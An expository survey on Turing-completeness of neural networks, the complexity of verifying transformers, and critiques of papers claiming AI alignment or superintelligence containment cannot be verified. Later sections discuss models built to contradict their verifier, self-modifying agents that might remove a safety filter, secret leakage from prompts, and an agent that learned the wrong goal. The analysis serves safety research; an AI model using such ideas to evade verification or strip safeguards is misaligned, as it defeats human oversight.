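A type of system is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, one fixed system of that type computes the same results on inputs of every length. Turing-completeness requires unlimited steps and memory. Proofs that neural networks are Turing-complete differ mainly in where the network stores its memory.

In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed how a recurrent network can store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of two numbers. In a simplified version of their method, the network stores the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1 as the binary fraction 0.1011. To add a symbol at the front, it adds 0 or 1 to the number and halves the result. To remove one, it doubles the number and drops the whole part. One number holds everything to the left of the machine's head, and the other holds everything to the right. The network needs only a fixed number of units,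 but its precision must grow with every tape cell it uses. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states.

A transformer can keep the tape in its own text and look things up there by attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with larger weights for better matches. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove that transformers with this kind of attention are Turing-complete if they can write out their reasoning and have information about the relative positions of tokens. The proof assumes unlimited precision and a context window (the text the model can take in at once) that grows with every token. *Constant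 Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) needs only a fixed number of bits, and its window has to grow only with the memory the computation uses, not with the number of steps.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such proofs describe a family of models, with longer inputs requiring a longer window or more bits per number. A deployed model has a fixed window and a fixed number format, so what it can compute depends on what the surrounding software does when the window is full.

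- If the software replaces older text with a summary, the system has constant memory and is no more powerful than a finite automaton. It cannot check, for example, whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text are identical.
- If the text waits in a queue, and the software removes one token from the front and adds one at the end at each step, the system has as much memory as the input is long. A window of two tokens is enough for this.
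- If the model can read and write an external memory without limit, the system is Turing-complete. If it can run Python programs on such a memory, this holds whatever the transformer itself can do.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if the whole text fits in its window. Rounding makes position codes repeat and turns small attention weights into zeros, so the model eventually confuses inputs that need different answers. Two such transformers become Turing-complete when a loop connects them to a growing memory and a few simple tools. One transformer decides whether to continue, the other carries out one step of a Turing machine, and the tools write the result to memory.

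Real systems therefore meet these assumptions only partly. An agent's loop can run until somebody stops it, but no real system has unlimited precision, and the agent's memory can grow only as far as someone provides storage.

These theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Qiao and colleagues had three open models evaluate 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations, either all at once or one operation at a time with an external memory. Working step by step raised accuracy on the longest expressions by 18 to 35 percentage points. But one model, GLM4.5-air, got 17 per cent of all the expressions wrong even when working step by step.

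### Deciding what a transformer accepts

Even a transformer that reads a text once and answers yes or no can be impossible to analyse in general, because the text can have any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. A verifier has to answer questions of this kind. For example, to show that a transformer accepts only texts in which a permitted value follows every key, it must show that no accepted text breaks this rule.

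No algorithm can decide, for every transformer of the kind theorists usually study, whether there is a text it accepts. A text can record a complete computation, with one row of symbols for the tape at each step. A transformer can check this record without carrying out the computation, by checking that each symbol fits its neighbours and the corresponding symbol in the previous row. Attention can find that corresponding symbol if every position has its own number. For any Turing machine, we can therefore build a transformer that accepts only records of the machine's complete runs, so it accepts some text exactly when the machine halts. This holds even if precision is limited to about log n bits for a text of n tokens, because that is enough to number the positions.

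Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove the same for a simpler, two-layer class that works mainly by counting symbols and comparing the counts. They use Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) uses the same problem to prove an undecidability result for transformers that have no information about token order.

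Limiting the length of the text makes the question decidable, since a verifier can try every text. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-complete if the limit n is written as n strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in ordinary digits. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which a certificate may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The notation matters for the same reason as in bounded halting. Using a fixed number of bits per number also makes the question decidable, even with no limit on the length of the text, because the codes for positions must eventually repeat. The problem is still at least as hard as everything in NEXPTIME.

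Bergsträßer and colleagues study a design in which attention selects the single best-matching position and can exclude everything later in the text. For these transformers, the question is EXPSPACE-complete, as is the question of whether two of them accept the same texts. The proof again uses records of computations, but each symbol now carries an N-bit address. Attention finds the corresponding symbol in the previous row by selecting the most recent position with the same address. There are 2^N addresses, so a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can check a computation that uses 2^N cells of memory.

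Such a computation can be a counter with 2^N binary digits that runs from all zeros to all ones. The transformer that checks it accepts no input shorter than 2^(2^N) symbols. For N = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols, too many to write down, so the transformer would appear to reject everything in any test that anyone could run.

Two papers from autumn 2026 study language models and agents with explicit limits. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, ask whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a secret. If the model chooses its tokens without randomness, certifying that no prompt does so is complete for co-NP, the class of problems in which every *no* answer has a short certificate (here, a prompt that leaks the secret). If the model samples its tokens at random and the probability of a leak must stay below some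 threshold, even checking one prompt means counting the random choices that reveal the secret, which raises the class to co-NP^PP. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, report that predicting whether an agent will run a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete when the agent's context, numbers and running time are limited.

| Question | Complexity | What an algorithm needs in the worst case | Source |
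|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept a text of any length, with precision that can grow? | Undecidable | No algorithm exists | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Does it accept a text of at most n tokens, n in strokes? | NP-complete | Exponential time by known methods | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same, with n in digits? | NEXPTIME-complete | At least exponential time (proved), doubly exponential by known methods | Sälzer and colleagues |
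| Does it accept a text of any length, with fixed precision and single-position attention? | EXPSPACE-complete | Exponential memory (proved), doubly exponential time by known methods | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Is every prompt of limited length free of leaks, without randomness? | co-NP-complete | Exponential time by known methods | Feng and Stiller |
| Does every such prompt leak with at most a given probability? | co-NP^PP-complete | Exponential time by known methods | Feng and Stiller |
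| Will an agent with limited resources run a dangerous program? | PSPACE-complete | Exponential time by known methods | Franco and Gershenson |

All these results describe the hardest systems of each size. Nobody has shown that training produces transformers with enormous counters inside them, and a verifier for transformers that cannot contain such counters might be much faster. Feng and Stiller found one class of transformers that can be certified in polynomial time. Their early layers combine only nearby tokens, within a range that grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, and a single attention head then attends to the whole text. With two layers that attend to the whole text, certification can be co-NP-complete again.

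### The objection that real machines are finite

Every real computer has finite memory, so any question about a deployed model's behaviour is decidable. A theorem about unlimited memory therefore does not by itself rule out verifying a deployed system, but the decision procedure that finite memory guarantees is useless in practice.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million tokens has 100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 possible full contexts. If it always picks the most likely next token and loses whatever drops out of the window, running it for that many steps would show whether it ever stops, as with any machine that has finitely many states. But that many steps far exceeds Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations. Even a recurrent network with a hidden state of fifteen 32-bit numbers has more than 10^144 possible states.

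Analysing the weights could be faster than trying every state, but a general translation into a simpler kind of machine has the same growth in size. The method in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* needs a matrix whose size grows like v^(2t) for a vocabulary of v tokens and texts cut off after t tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a cut-off of ten tokens, v^(2t) is about 10^94.

The limit also has to apply to the whole system. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent whose prompt is short but whose tools can use unlimited memory. For each prompt length, there is a finite table that lists the unsafe prompts, but no algorithm can produce the table for every length. An agent that can get more storage while it runs has no fixed memory limit that a verifier could rely on.

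Finiteness helps when there are few enough inputs to try them all. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and recorded the responses to 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random test of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in an expected 41 per cent of those cases. The complete check found every leak, but its result applied only to the exact way the model was run. In one of 48 cases, processing prompts in batches gave a different verdict from processing them one at a time.

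Fixed precision also makes it possible to calculate how long test inputs need to be. Yang and colleagues study how long a learner's examples must be for it to identify a rule that holds for texts of every length. If the precision inside attention can grow with the text, no algorithm can calculate this length from the size of the rule. With fixed precision, a length exponential in the rule's size is always enough and sometimes necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the number of examples needed is also exponential. These exponential requirements are far better than having no computable limit, but they are still infeasible to meet for all but very small rules.

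### Proving that a trained network follows an algorithm

A small fixed-precision network no longer has this calculable test length once it can use unlimited external memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) proves this and then shows how to establish correctness on inputs of every length without relying on tests.

Their networks control an agent on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step the agent reads one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The network multiplies its hidden state by a matrix that depends on the symbol read. Two more matrices score each possible symbol and move, and the agent uses the highest-scoring symbol and move. The network learns to imitate a hand-written program, called the expert. The training data include what the expert reads, writes and does next, but not its internal states.

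Networks trained on only 25 additions of binary numbers with up to three digits passed every test up to the chosen maximum of 5,000 digits. For binary multiplication, 100 examples with up to five digits were enough to pass every test up to 1,000 digits. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to simulate a Turing machine from a description on the grid. After training on 75 runs of five machines, with inputs of up to five symbols, it passed tests with up to 500 symbols, including tests on five machines that were not in its training data. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and successful decimal networks got every step right.

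Such results don't prove that a network will be right on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues constructed agents for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert on every input of the lengths used in training but stop too early on some longer ones. The faulty agents need only 14 and 38 states, compared with 11 and 32 for the experts. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent the faulty agents, yet most of these networks learned a rule that kept working on longer inputs. Nobody knows exactly why training favoured that rule, or how reliably it will do so.

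No algorithm can compute, for every pair of grid agents, a test length L such that if the two agents behave identically on all inputs up to length L, they behave identically on all inputs. The proof uses the halting problem.

1. Take any Turing machine N and starting input w. Build two agents that, on an input of length m, each simulate N on w for exactly m steps, with identical reads, writes and moves.
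2. If N has halted within those m steps, the two agents finish with different actions. Otherwise they finish with the same action.
3. The agents therefore behave identically on all inputs exactly when N never halts on w.
4. Suppose an algorithm could calculate L. We could run both agents on every input up to that length, and each run would end. If they always agreed, N would never halt, and if they ever disagreed, N would halt. This would solve the halting problem.

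A correct L exists for every pair of agents, because if the two differ at all, there is a shortest input on which they differ. If we build the pair from Antihydra, the agents agree on every input short enough to write down, but nobody knows whether they agree on all inputs.

Papazov and colleagues avoid this obstacle by looking inside the trained network. They first extract a program with few states, using one of two methods. The first method runs the network many times, groups hidden states that lie close together, and treats each group as one program state. If the groups lead to contradictory transitions, it makes them smaller and tries again. The second method uses networks whose matrices contain probabilities and continues training with a penalty that pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. It then picks the largest probability in each column to get a definite transition.

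The next step is to prove that the extracted program does exactly what the expert does. The proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "carry a digit to the left", and lists which states of the extracted program can occur in each phase. For every symbol the agent can encounter in a phase, the proof checks that both programs write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states. It also shows that the phases cover every valid input. By induction, the two programs agree at every step, however long the input is. One program extracted for binary addition has 22 states, twice as many as the expert, and its proof requires 50 checks. The proof for decimal multiplication requires 1,509.

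There are eight such proofs, covering binary and decimal arithmetic and the simulation of Turing machines. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated them, and Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments. Separate programs check the finite lists of transitions. The proofs don't contradict the result about test lengths, which only rules out a method that works for every pair of agents. Here the expert follows a known algorithm, so the proofs can use facts about it, such as where a carried digit must end up.

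The proofs apply to the extracted programs, and their results hold for a trained network only under an extra assumption. For the first extraction method, the assumption is that no further run would change the extracted program. For the second, it is that the hidden state always stays so close to the intended one that neither the deviation nor rounding can change the highest-scoring action. Papazov and colleagues found evidence for both assumptions in finite samples of runs but proved neither. Anyone who needs certainty could run the extracted program instead of the network.

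The method requires a small network and an exact algorithm to compare it with. The largest arithmetic network has about 162,000 parameters, and the expert served as a complete specification. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks exact claims about small transformer circuits and explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

Proving that a learned program follows its instructions is also different from predicting the result of following them. The extracted Turing machine simulator provably runs every binary Turing machine correctly, so it would run Antihydra correctly, but the proof doesn't help determine whether Antihydra halts.

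## Arguments that alignment cannot be verified

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals that people intend it to have. Several papers argue that nobody can verify this, at least for very capable systems. They build on the halting problem, Rice's theorem and related results about running time and proof. These results are well established, but the conclusions about AI need further premises, some of which are false.

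### Containing a superintelligence

The most widely reported argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input, acts on the world through its output and can simulate any Turing machine. To contain R, a control program must block it whenever it would harm humans on input D, and let it run otherwise. The argument has four steps.

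1. The control program needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always stops and correctly answers whether R harms humans on input D.
2. For any Turing machine T and input I, someone can write a program that runs T on I and then carries out a harmful action. Running T harms nobody, so this program does harm exactly when T halts on I.
3. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure works for all programs and inputs.
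4. A superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine, and its programming language includes a harmful action. Nobody can therefore compute whether it will do harm, and containment is impossible.

Steps 1 to 3 apply the proof of Rice's theorem to the property "harms humans". Only step 4 is specific to superintelligence, and it does not follow. A program that can simulate every Turing machine need not do anything harmful when a simulation halts. An interpreter that runs any program it receives, but skips the harmful instruction, is still universal, and it provably never carries out that instruction. Step 4 would work only if, for every T and I, R had some input on which it runs T on I and then does harm if T halts.

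The definition of containment is also very demanding. A control program that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless would prevent all harm, but it doesn't meet the definition because it also blocks some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that Harm would have to simulate R. Simulation is unnecessary, since bound propagation can prove limits on a network's output without running the network on each input.

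The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the theorem about arbitrary programs but points out that engineers need to check particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. People can simulate any Turing machine with pencil and paper, but this ability does not make them unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that an AI system may still be unpredictable in practice, because complex programs have unintended consequences.

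Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that verification methods for restricted programs would not help here, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as input. But engineers have verified individual programs written in Turing-complete languages, including an operating system, so using such a language does not by itself make a program unverifiable.

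The 2021 paper is more cautious than an earlier preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). The later paper claims only that *total* containment is impossible, and adds that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press summary, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, has no such qualification.

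The preprint also compares containment with the Busy Beaver game. When it appeared, nobody had determined whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt, and a superintelligence would be far more complicated than any of them. The bbchallenge collaboration has since settled every five-state machine, although the general problem remains undecidable. The comparison still shows how hard small programs can be to analyze, but it no longer supports inferring from a problem's undecidability that nobody can settle particular cases.

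### Building systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem but reach a more constructive conclusion. They assume we already have a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide this correctly for every model. Their example is a model that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

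Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this part restates established theorems. They add a proposal to build systems from parts that provably have the desired property, using operations that preserve it, instead of checking arbitrary models. For example, a layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, so a network with finitely many layers does too. Trying every input is usually infeasible, so they suggest running the judge on every output and replacing any it rejects with a default it accepts.

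This filter is the strongest part of the proposal. The combined system satisfies the judge by construction, so nobody has to understand or analyse the network inside it. The filter needs a judge that always stops and an acceptable default for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car travelling at speed may have no safe default.

If a system's halting is decidable, its other properties are also decidable when inputs have a fixed size, but not always when inputs can be any length. Melo and colleagues make the claim without this restriction. Like the grid agents, a program can be built from a Turing machine so that it stops on every input but misbehaves on some input exactly when the machine halts. A general method for detecting this misbehavior would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

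An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, even if each call does. A step counter can force it to stop, but the judge still evaluates one output at a time, and two messages that each look harmless might together reveal a password. To catch this, the judge would have to examine the whole sequence of actions. Melo and colleagues agree that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

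They also want checking to be feasible, and suggest a limit of about 2^80 steps. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take two weeks to run that many. But if the check has to go through every state of the system, the system can have at most 80 bits of memory, or ten bytes. Checking a larger system within the limit requires a proof that covers many states at once.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

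*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a time limit and concludes that no verifier can be sound, general and tractable at once. A general verifier approves every aligned system and covers an unlimited range of inputs. A tractable one finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system. The verifier must answer "aligned" or "unaligned" and cannot abstain. The paper's first version, from March 2026, gives three reasons for the impossibility result.

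- A sound and general verifier would solve an NP-hard problem for ReLU networks, and an undecidable one for transformers that can reason for unlimited steps.
- Exchanging two hidden units, along with their weights, changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs. If alignment depends on the internal activity, two such networks can differ in alignment, while a sound verifier has to give them the same verdict.
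- In polynomial time, a verifier can test only finitely many inputs. Another system may behave identically on all of those and differently elsewhere.

*No Certificate for Alignment*, a revised version from May 2026, claims two independent impossibilities instead of three and describes the conflict as one between soundness, completeness and tractability.

If P differs from NP, the first reason alone proves the theorem. A verifier that always gives the right verdict solves the underlying decision problem, which is NP-hard and so cannot be solved in polynomial time. To this extent, the trilemma restates the known hardness of checking ReLU networks. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, similarly argues that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error.

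The argument about hidden units contradicts another of the theorem's conditions. Agarwal requires alignment to be a semantic property, meaning it depends only on what a system computes, so two networks with the same output on every input must be equally aligned. The evidence offered that such networks can differ in alignment comes from systems that compute different functions. In one experiment, agents trained on game levels with a coin at the far end learned to run to the end instead of seeking the coin. Such an agent behaves like a coin-seeking one in training but differently when the coin is elsewhere.

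The verifier has the system itself and can read its parameters, which the argument about finite tests leaves out. Suppose a program misbehaves only if a number in its input exceeds a threshold stored in its parameters. No finite set of tests can rule out a threshold just above the largest number tested, but a verifier can read the threshold in one step. Large networks are much harder to read, but the difficulty comes from limits on computation and current methods, not from missing information.

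Agarwal points out that giving up one of the three requirements makes the other two achievable. Limiting the inputs is the proposed way to keep soundness and speed, but it is not enough by itself, because the formula networks used to prove NP-hardness already have inputs between 0 and 1. Verification becomes fast when the verifier is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, bound propagation without branching is sound and takes polynomial time, but it leaves some questions unanswered.

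The paper also argues, without relying on a theorem, that a statement such as "this model is 99 per cent aligned" has no definite meaning, because alignment has no agreed specification. Someone would first have to supply a formula for it.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) distinguishes undecidable obstacles from intractable ones but calls both "unverifiable". An exhaustive search can decide whether a fixed system is safe in one finite environment, but the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. No algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds in all finite environments.

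The second result is Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which sentences of first-order logic are true in every finite structure. Like the proof about transformers, its proof uses a record of a Turing machine's complete run. A first-order sentence can describe such a record, and the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts.

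Gumbau Mezquita uses this against Melo and colleagues, arguing that a finite, halting machine allows a certificate for only one configuration. That objection matters if a single certificate has to cover hardware and environments of every size. For a system with fixed memory in a specified environment, only the PSPACE result applies. That result concerns the hardest specifications a particular logic can express, so it may not apply to a developer's one simple specification. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that some specifications need exponential time if P differs from PSPACE, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

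The more original part concerns systems that modify themselves. A modification rule is a program that takes the text of the current system and produces the text of its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the successor keeps the original's safety status (safe or unsafe). The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status under this rule". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe after its next change. If so, only a system that has stopped changing what it computes could have a lasting safety certificate.

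This conclusion does not follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, "safe" means that a program halts on every input. The rule turns any program into one that runs forever on every input except possibly zero. If we know the current system is safe, we also know its successor is not. The only undecidable part is whether the current system is safe.

A different rule does give the intended result. Suppose the current system responds to every input by printing the text of some program T. We can assume that printing this text is harmless, so the current system is safe. Its successor takes a number n, runs T for n steps and misbehaves if T has halted. The successor is safe only if T never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every T whether it halts.

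The best reply is to restrict the rule, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem then need not apply. Developers could require every proposed successor to come with a proof of safety, though they would then reject safe changes whose proofs nobody can find. They could also put a filter like the one Melo and colleagues describe around the system and prevent the system from altering it. The system could then change forever while its outputs continued to satisfy the judge. A lasting guarantee therefore requires only that some part of the system stay fixed.

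Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a weaker supervisor would miss violations and a capable enough one would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument leaves out certificates, which are proofs that a strong system could supply to a simple, fixed checker, much as the bbchallenge contributors supplied theirs to Coq.

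The paper's last theorem is about verifiers that observe a system on finitely many inputs and approve it if its behaviour on all of them looks correct. For any such verifier, one can construct a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. This is true of testing, but the paper extends it to every verifier that finishes. The argument does not apply to the proofs that programs extracted from trained networks add correctly, which cover inputs of every length because they use the transition rules as well as observed behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular deployed system will fail is an empirical question that cannot be answered by a universal theorem.

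### Compliant cases that a verifier cannot certify

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers single decisions instead of whole systems. A case x consists of an input, an output and a formal policy, such as a minimum stopping distance. The case is compliant if the output satisfies the policy on that input. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly require a program about as long as the digits themselves.

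The verifier is a fixed set of axioms that proves only true statements. It has unlimited time and can leave a case unresolved. Hasan proves that, for all sufficiently large n, these axioms cannot prove any statement of the form "x is compliant and K(x) is greater than n", where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If they could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement, and then print x. Apart from a fixed part, the program only has to contain n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, the program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement that K(x) is greater than n.

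The proof is correct, but it is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem with "x is compliant" added to the statement. It shows only that the axioms fail to prove that x is complex. Hasan concludes that they also fail to prove that some complex cases are compliant, which is a different claim.

Suppose the policy requires a car's stopping distance to be shorter than the gap ahead, and the input contains both distances along with a million random digits of sensor noise. Comparing the two distances proves that the case is compliant. The axioms cannot prove that the noise has no short description, but the proof of compliance doesn't depend on that. Whenever a program can check a policy case by case, running it certifies every compliant case, however complex. Hasan's conclusion can hold for a policy that no program can check, such as one that requires a given program never to halt, but Gödel's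 and Turing's results already cover such policies.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This helps when the proof is easier to check than the policy, but it would not avoid the claimed limit, because if a case's compliance cannot be proved from the axioms, the system has no proof to attach.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

A common reply to undecidability is to let the verifier answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) allow this in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* and still prove a limit.

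- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain on any question.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, a system A uses no randomness, always stops, and answers questions about whether programs halt.

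1. Write a program G that asks A whether G halts. If A answers yes, G loops forever. Otherwise G stops.
2. If A answered yes, it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers yes, so G stops.
3. If A answered no, it would also be wrong. It must therefore abstain.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. They have solved a problem that A cannot solve.

The result extends to systems that use randomness and to other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a listed harmful state, provided that running A does not itself lead to that state. In a version with a time limit, for any number of steps T, some program has a short proof, given trust in A, that it does not halt within T steps, but an accurate A that runs for slightly less than T steps has to answer "don't know" about that program. Panigrahy and Sharan also allow A to state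 probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25. If such a system always stops, it always abstains on some program that halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

The strongest objection is that the human solution assumes, without proof, that A is accurate. A can also work out that G halts *if* A is accurate, but it cannot simply answer "yes" because that answer would change what G does. People can be put in the same position. Someone asked "Will you answer no to this question?" cannot truthfully answer yes or no, while an onlooker who sees them stay silent knows that the answer is no. The human advantage over A likewise comes from being outside the question rather than from better reasoning.

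Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than machines in general, and they distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds can do things no machine can. They also acknowledge that an accurate system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. A second system that trusts A could solve G, although there would be a similar problem that it could not solve. This obstacle does not affect a developer who uses A to check a model that never calls A.

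The paper adds to the classical theorems a useful distinction between being accurate and being known to be accurate. It also shows that a verifier allowed to abstain still faces some limits. The limitation it identifies is small, however, because the unsolvable program has to contain the verifier or a description of how it works.

### From every program to this one

The table compares what each argument assumes about the verifier and its task.

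| Argument | Ranges over | May the verifier abstain? | Time limit | What has to be safe or aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | All programs and inputs | No | None | Effects on humans, reduced to one harmful instruction |
| Melo and colleagues | All models | No | None | Every output, according to a judge program |
| Agarwal | All systems in a broad class, on all inputs | No | Polynomial | The system, by a score with no agreed formula |
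| Gumbau Mezquita, fixed system | All programs, all finite environments, or all specifications for one environment | No | Polynomial in the PSPACE result, otherwise none | What the program computes |
| Gumbau Mezquita, changing system | All programs under one modification rule | No | None | What the next version computes |
| Hasan | All cases, for one set of axioms | Yes | None | One output under a formal policy |
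| Panigrahy and Sharan | A program built around the given verifier | Yes | None, or T steps | Whether the program halts or enters a listed state |

An undecidability theorem shows that every verifier fails on at least one system, which does not imply that any particular system is impossible to verify. That would require a single system on which every verifier fails, and none exists, because either a program that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about any given system. A particular system could still have a safety property that is true but unprovable from accepted axioms, just as the 215-state machine runs forever but ZF cannot prove it, if ZF is consistent. None of these papers identifies a trained model with such a property.

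The conclusion is more plausible if the builder cannot choose the system's form. Both CSER and Melo et al. assume that builders can design a system to be verifiable. But developers train large language models instead of writing them line by line, and if only training produces sufficiently capable systems, developers have to check whatever it produces. The hardness results would then be relevant, but a trained model is still one finite object, and someone would also have to show that training tends to produce the hard cases.

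An adversary might deliberately build a model that runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. This construction fails if the verifier needs more steps than the model can perform, because the model has to finish running the verifier before it can contradict the result. A developer who can use much more computation for checking than the model can use for acting is therefore safe from it, though not from other ways of hiding bad behaviour.

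An agent that can modify itself, by installing new tools or training its own successor, may become any of infinitely many programs. If nothing limits what it can become, checking the deployed system is not enough, and no general method can check every possible successor. A fixed filter or a requirement for proofs can limit the possibilities, but only if the agent cannot remove that safeguard.

Verification is harder in an open-ended environment, because the system's effects then depend on things outside it. Suppose an agent sends a program to a stranger who will run it and cause damage if it halts. Whether the agent does harm depends on whether that program halts, however simple the agent is. Developers could forbid the agent to send programs and verify that it obeys, but it might still cause harm in another way. To prove something about the agent's effects, they need a model of the people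 and machines that receive its outputs, and the proof applies to the real world only as far as that model is correct.

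## Forecasting a system without running it

A proof that an agent never sends anyone a program has to cover every situation the agent could meet. Predicting what the agent will do tomorrow from a known starting state requires the result of only one run, which is often far easier to get. A laptop runs an ACAS Xu network on one set of inputs in well under a second, whereas some of the original proofs about all inputs took days.

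A proof that covers every run of a system can also make a single run easy to predict. The grid agents of Papazov and colleagues take about 50 million steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers, but anyone who knows that an agent adds correctly can predict its answer with about 5,000 one-digit additions.

A question about a system's behavior up to a fixed time, such as an agent's state after t steps, is decidable because one can run a copy for t steps. It remains unclear whether any method is faster than running the copy.

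### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after t steps with substantially less work than carrying out all t steps. This is too imprecise to be a mathematical statement, because it doesn't specify what counts as "substantially less" work or what kind of computer the method may use. The time hierarchy theorem implies one exact version, that no single method can predict every program much faster than running it, but it does not show that any particular simple system is irreducible.

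The best-known candidate is Rule 110, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once by the same rule. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1. A 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Every other cell stays the same. Starting from a single 1, the pattern grows to the left, and its next five rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

The cellular automaton Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) encodes the machine and its tape in a central pattern and two repeating patterns that fill the row on either side. In the original construction, the automaton seemed to need exponentially more steps than the machine it simulated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that a polynomial number of steps is enough. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that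 Rule 110 can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in on the order of t^2·log t steps.

This improvement makes a prediction problem P-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given cell will be 1 after t steps, where the input contains t as a row of t strokes. Direct simulation solves it in polynomial time, and because the imitation is fast, every problem in P can be translated into it quickly on many processors. If polynomially many processors working together could always find the cell's value in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log t, every problem in P would have an equally fast parallel solution. Most complexity theorists think some problems in P have no such solution, but this assumption, P ≠ NC, is unproven.

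*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and concludes that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence, but P-completeness doesn't imply this. A table can store, for each of the 2^24 possible blocks of 24 cells, the state of the middle eight cells eight steps later. One lookup then replaces 64 cell updates, and larger tables replace more. P-completeness also allows a method that takes t^1.5 operations where direct simulation takes t^2. If P ≠ NC, it rules out only the huge parallel speed-up.

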